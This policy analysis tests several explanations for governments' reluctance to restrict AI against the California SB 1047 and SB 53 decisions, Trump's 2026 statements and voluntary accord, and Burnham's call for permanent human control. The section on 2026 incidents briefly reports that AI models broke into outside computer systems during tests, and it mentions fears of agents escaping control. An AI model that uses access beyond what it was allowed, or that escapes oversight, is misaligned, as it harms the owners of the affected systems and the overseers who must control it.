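Prospect theory, ordinary differences of belief, electoral incentives and industry pressure could each explain why governments have mostly let AI companies set their own limits. For each explanation, the table gives a prediction about an official deciding whether to restrict AI and an observation that would count against the explanation. L is the size of the catastrophe, and the percentages come from the earlier example of a 1 percent chance.

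| Explanation | What the official should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, with the status quo as reference point | Treat AI's benefits as a bonus and refuse the risk unless they exceed about 7% of L | Accepting the risk for a small benefit |
| Prospect theory, with a lead over China as reference point | Give up a little of the lead to remove a small risk, but take more risks after falling behind | A leading country refuses cheap limits, or a trailing one seeks them |
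| Prospect theory, with promised growth as reference point | Give up as much as 2.6% of L to remove the risk, but less than 1% of L to halve it | Giving up a lot of growth for partial protection |
| Ordinary weighing with different beliefs | Restrict AI more after concluding that the danger is greater or that a rule works better | Changing policy when neither the options nor the official's estimates have changed |
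| Electoral incentives | Do what voters will reward at the next election | Defying those voters shortly before they vote |
| Industry pressure | Do what the most influential companies want | Imposing limits that those companies oppose |

Prospect theory has three rows because its prediction depends on the reference point. To test it fairly, researchers have to identify that point using documents or statements from before the decision. Officials' stated reasons help, but politicians often choose reasons that will appeal to the public.

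### California's veto in 2024 and new law in 2025

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required safety testing of powerful AI models before their release, according to The Hill. It would also have made developers liable in some circumstances for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

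Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also warned that it could hold back innovation. But he did not dismiss the danger, and agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) quotes his office as saying that the bill fell short of a comprehensive solution to "potential catastrophic risks".

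Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk by casualties and dollars of damage. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he told state senators that the law would help California monitor, evaluate and respond to "critical safety incidents".

Newsom's public statements give little sign that he thought catastrophe more likely in 2025 than in 2024, but the two bills he considered were different. SB 1047 would have required testing and imposed liability, while SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. An official could reject SB 1047 and sign SB 53 without any change in beliefs or values.

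For instance, in the 1 percent example, suppose a strict bill brings a sure loss of 2 units and halves the chance of losing 90, while a mild bill brings a sure loss of 0.1 units and lowers that chance by a fifth. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for the California bills.

| Bill | Cost | Most it is worth by expected value | By prospect theory, if both options are losses | By logarithmic utility |
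|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

All three methods reject the strict bill and accept the mild one, so we can't tell from Newsom's two decisions which method he used, if any.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 resembles one prediction of prospect theory, that people value partial protection much less than complete protection. He complained that the bill would leave smaller models uncovered. But SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also concentrates on the most advanced models and places weaker demands on their developers. If incomplete protection had been his decisive objection in 2024, it should have counted at least as heavily against SB 53.

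Before either decision, an analyst could plausibly have taken California's long-standing view of itself as the center of the AI industry as the reference point. Newsom's veto message noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Office of the Governor of California's 2025 announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, has the same emphasis in its title. Since the reference point was the same in both years, it cannot by itself explain why the decisions differed.

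Industry pressure is consistent with both decisions. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, and the milder SB 53 followed what Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, calls "a tumultuous year of negotiations". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. However, the industry was also divided over SB 1047, which Elon Musk supported.

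Companies' objections can also influence an official who isn't trying to please them, because companies know more than the governor's office about what a rule would cost. To separate the effect of pressure from the effect of information, a researcher would need to know whether Newsom gave more weight to objections from powerful companies than to equally well-supported objections from others. The public record of the two bills doesn't contain enough evidence to determine this.

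Newsom's decisions are hard to predict from his electoral incentives. California's constitution barred him from a third term as governor, but he was a possible presidential candidate. A future candidate might want both credit for protecting the public and support from wealthy technology executives, and those aims could favor different decisions on the same bill.

### Trump from "hoax" to guardrails

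President Trump's position seemed to change much faster. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The next day, in Ireland, Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

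On September 14, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that he also described efforts to restrict AI as a conspiracy that pleased only China.

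Ten days later, before a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two countries still agreed that week to set up a channel to handle AI incidents.

On September 29, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth and signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of several AI companies. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors and create board committees to review the auditors' findings. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner,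 Mills and Curi, 2026).

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Its stated purposes were to keep the United States in the lead and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Trump's Republican Party lost both houses of Congress on November 3. In an interview broadcast on November 8, CBS asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. He said the dangers were manageable and "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns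 against robust regulations*, 2026).

The change was smaller than the headlines made it seem. Trump's tone changed several times, but he fairly consistently preferred voluntary measures. He had mentioned guardrails the day before his "hoax" posts, and neither the accord nor the task force imposed a binding rule on AI companies.

Differences of belief explain the September statements well. Under both expected value and prospect theory, an official who thinks a catastrophe won't happen has no reason to give up anything to prevent it. Trump also argued that winning the race would help address AI's risks, which would make slowing down dangerous as well as expensive. By November he was calling the risks manageable, which implies that they are real and not a hoax. If his public statements reflected his private beliefs, he had come to take the danger more seriously.

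But his statements about the danger may have come from his enthusiasm for AI. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found that people who see more benefit in an activity tend to see less risk in it. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) connects Trump's support for AI to the race with China, the construction of data centers and the booming stock market, and writes that Trump had come to see the boom as his own. Someone who wants AI to succeed that much might deny its dangers without examining them.

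An analyst could have named the lead over China as a reference point well before September. The administration called its AI strategy *Winning the Race* in July 2025, and the Department of Defense wrote in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. The analyst could also have named promised growth in advance, or stock prices, which fell slightly on the morning of September 14 as investors considered that AI construction might slow.

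Even with these reference points, prospect theory is a poor explanation for Trump's resistance to limits. At a 1 percent risk, it predicts that a government would be more willing to give up some of its lead for complete protection than if it went by expected value. His resistance makes more sense if he thought the risk was far below 1 percent, expected limits to do little good, or considered falling behind China extremely harmful, and none of these reasons depends on prospect theory.

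A lead over China doesn't explain the change in tone either. In September, Trump described regulation as a threat to America's lead, and in November he was still worried about finishing second. An analyst who claims that his reference point had changed from China to something else would need evidence from before the interview.

A preference for the status quo explains why Trump said at the summit that he wanted to leave AI alone, much as MPs preferred whichever economic plan a question described as existing policy. It explains the new task force less well. His words in September also don't fit the table's prediction that officials who treat AI's benefits as a bonus will be especially cautious, because he spoke of AI-driven growth as something that regulation would take away.

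Electoral incentives explain Trump's statements in November better than those in September. In *Transcript*, an opinion podcast recorded the day after the "hoax" posts, Sargent (2026) argues that Trump was undermining Republicans' efforts to appear concerned about AI before the midterm elections. Trump could not run for president again, so he may have cared less about midterm voters than his party's candidates did. After the losses that Douthat, Messick and Court (2026) describe in *60 Minutes Transcript*, he would soon need Democratic votes to pass legislation, which gave him a practical reason to sound more flexible. In the CBS interview he said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

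The timing counts against this explanation. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the elections, and NPR describes it as part of an effort to address Americans' fears. The campaign could also have influenced the accord, but then he would have been responding to voters before he lost, not because he lost. Within two weeks of the interview, he was again opposing robust regulation, this time in front of foreign leaders.

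Company leaders were pressing Trump in different directions. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all wanted more government oversight, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, thought the alarm was excessive. Trump sided with Huang and asked why an industry's leaders would seek regulation that might bankrupt them. One possible answer is that each company would prefer to slow down if its rivals had to as well, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes.

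Industry influence is easier to see in the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company leaders had drafted its principles. The companies already used or had previously promised some of its measures. Amodei and Huang both signed, and companies that disagreed about the danger could all accept an agreement that left enforcement mostly to themselves.

### Burnham's call for permanent human control

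On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham also announced he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

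Burnham's stated reason was his belief about the danger and how soon it might arrive. If he had recently concluded that self-improving AI was close, ordinary weighing would explain why he called for action in November rather than a year earlier. But he might also have believed this for some time and waited until Britain's G20 presidency was near, because it gave Britain more influence. We can't tell from the announcement how likely he thinks a loss of control is or how much growth he would give up to prevent it.

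Prospect theory can also account for the wording. People control their machines today, so giving up that control would count as a loss from the status quo. "Always" implies complete protection, which people tend to overvalue. An analyst could have predicted that most leaders would treat human control as something they already had. But even someone with no loss aversion would want to keep control, and demanding absolute control in a speech is much easier than giving up a profitable technology to secure it.

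Promised growth was another possible reference point. In January 2025 the previous prime minister's government publicized an estimate that AI could add as much as £47 billion a year to the British economy. If Burnham's ministers already counted on that money, prospect theory predicts that they would resist costly rules that only partly reduced the risk. So far they have avoided the choice, because the proposed compact might cost Britain little.

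Comparing Britain with the United States counts against the version of prospect theory based on technological leadership. Britain's AI industry is much smaller than America's or China's. Under that theory, a country that felt it had fallen behind should be more willing to gamble to catch up, yet the British leader asked for limits while the American president refused them. Ordinary interests explain this more easily, because international limits would restrain the leading countries most and Britain would still share in the protection.

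A parliamentary committee had asked for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A straightforward explanation is that a British law could do little about models built elsewhere, and companies might move work abroad to escape it. Waiting for other countries is therefore reasonable if an agreement is likely, but otherwise it becomes a way to postpone an unpopular or difficult decision.

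Industry pressure could have caused the same delay, since companies usually prefer general principles to binding national rules, but the announcement alone does not show whether it did. Electoral incentives are also hard to test. Britain need not hold its next general election until 2029, so Burnham faced less immediate pressure than American politicians did, although a prime minister can lose parliament's support at any time.

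A decision that forced Burnham to choose between investment and lower risk would test the explanations better than the speech. For example, Britain might be offered a compact that delayed a large investment in return for a small reduction in risk. Researchers could ask officials beforehand for their risk estimates and growth expectations, then check which explanation predicted his decision.

### Whether the 2026 incidents changed officials' beliefs

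Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Amodei argued for slowing down, citing a July attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

An official could reasonably change policy after such an incident. Suppose the official initially sees a 10 percent chance that AI agents are generally hard to contain, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if they are and 0.5 percent if they are not. The official's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then 0.95 percent.

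Now suppose a serious incident during the summer is four times as likely if agents are hard to contain (80 percent) as it is if they aren't (20 percent). By the usual rule for updating probabilities, an incident raises the chance that agents are hard to contain from 10 to about 31 percent:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.31

The estimated chance of catastrophe roughly doubles, to about 1.9 percent. In the example from the beginning, a government using expected value should slow AI when the chance exceeds 1.1 percent, so this official would now slow it. Doubling the estimate would be rational even though nobody died in the incident. Further incidents with the same cause would raise the estimate by less, because they would give the official less new information.

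Vividness could produce the same policy by making AI disasters easier to recall. Officials' later actions should help distinguish the two explanations. If officials have learned that AI agents are hard to contain, their concern should extend to different-looking dangers with the same cause and last after news coverage fades. They are more likely to guard against a repeat of the same event and then lose interest if they are reacting to a memorable story.

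The measures agreed in late September fit either account, since guarding against what has just gone wrong is both a natural response to a vivid event and what a competent engineer would do. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord included protections against unintended access to computer systems. The United States and China agreed on their channel for AI-related incidents in the same month.

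Burnham's warning looks somewhat more like a response to a general change in beliefs, because it concerned self-improving AI rather than another break-in. But he might have been worried about self-improvement before the summer. California also gives reason for caution about crediting the incidents, because Newsom signed a law on reporting and responding to AI safety incidents in September 2025, almost a year before the most publicized ones.

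The timing in the United States suggests that publicity mattered as well as evidence. The first major break-in happened in July, but the most intense political argument came in September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post and Amodei's essay. However, officials had also learned more by then, because the essay interpreted recent evidence and companies disclosed further incidents that month.

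A dramatic event may not move everyone. Trump called AI risk a hoax two months after the July attack, when the evidence was available and the story was still fresh. Other officials heard the same news and asked for stronger oversight. Trump may have been unmoved, or he may have become more worried in private while defending his policy in public.

A better test is possible because the Institute for Security and Technology finished its survey of national security practitioners on July 15, before the disclosures. Researchers could ask the same people again how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. If their estimates had risen while the risk they would accept stayed the same, the incidents would have changed their beliefs. If their policy preferences had changed but their estimates had not, the vividness of the incidents or political pressure would be a better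 explanation. The second survey would also need to ask what respondents had learned since July, because AI models improved over the same months.

### What voters want and what they reward

Most Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

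If politicians simply followed such polls, the United States would probably have stricter rules. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters, suggests why it doesn't. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

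Their research concerned floods, storms and similar disasters, not AI. But the incentive may be stronger for AI because the disaster is rarer. If a 1 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, a president who serves four years has a 99.6 percent chance of leaving office without a catastrophe, whatever precautions the government takes. Voters can't easily tell whether a precaution worked, but they can quickly see a canceled data center or a fall in the stock market.

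A politician who cares only about votes could therefore neglect the risk while estimating it accurately and giving losses no extra weight. An observer could mistake this neglect for rounding 1 percent down to zero. Healy and Malhotra's result explains underspending on precautions that voters don't notice better than prospect theory does, but it doesn't explain Burnham's decision to make human control a prominent international cause.

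The polls and the disaster study measure different things, since people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote on prices, immigration or health care. The AP-NORC question also didn't cover how much growth people would give up to slow AI. In the five-country survey described earlier, people gave AI a lower priority than several other problems. A politician who read only the 64 percent figure might overestimate how many votes an AI law would win.

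Opposition to data centers may win more votes because people experience the buildings directly. At the September meeting, Trump said the companies had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs near the sites. Voters can see those benefits before the next election and know whom to credit, but the benefits do nothing to prevent AI agents from escaping human control.

The 2026 incidents could change this incentive by giving officials something visible to respond to. After an attack, a president can announce a task force or an emergency channel and receive credit even if another attack never comes. The companies also promised independent audits, which are closer to preparedness than to cleanup, but these were voluntary and required little public spending.

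The November elections don't show whether voters punished Republicans for Trump's position on AI, because people voted on many other issues and the party also lost contests where AI may have mattered little. A more useful test would compare similar districts where candidates took different positions on AI, separating out those with a disputed data center. If candidates gained votes by supporting safety tests before any local incident, that would be evidence against extending Healy and Malhotra's finding to AI. If they gained votes only by opposing data centers or responding to an attack, politicians would still have little electoral reason to prepare for a catastrophe that had not happened.
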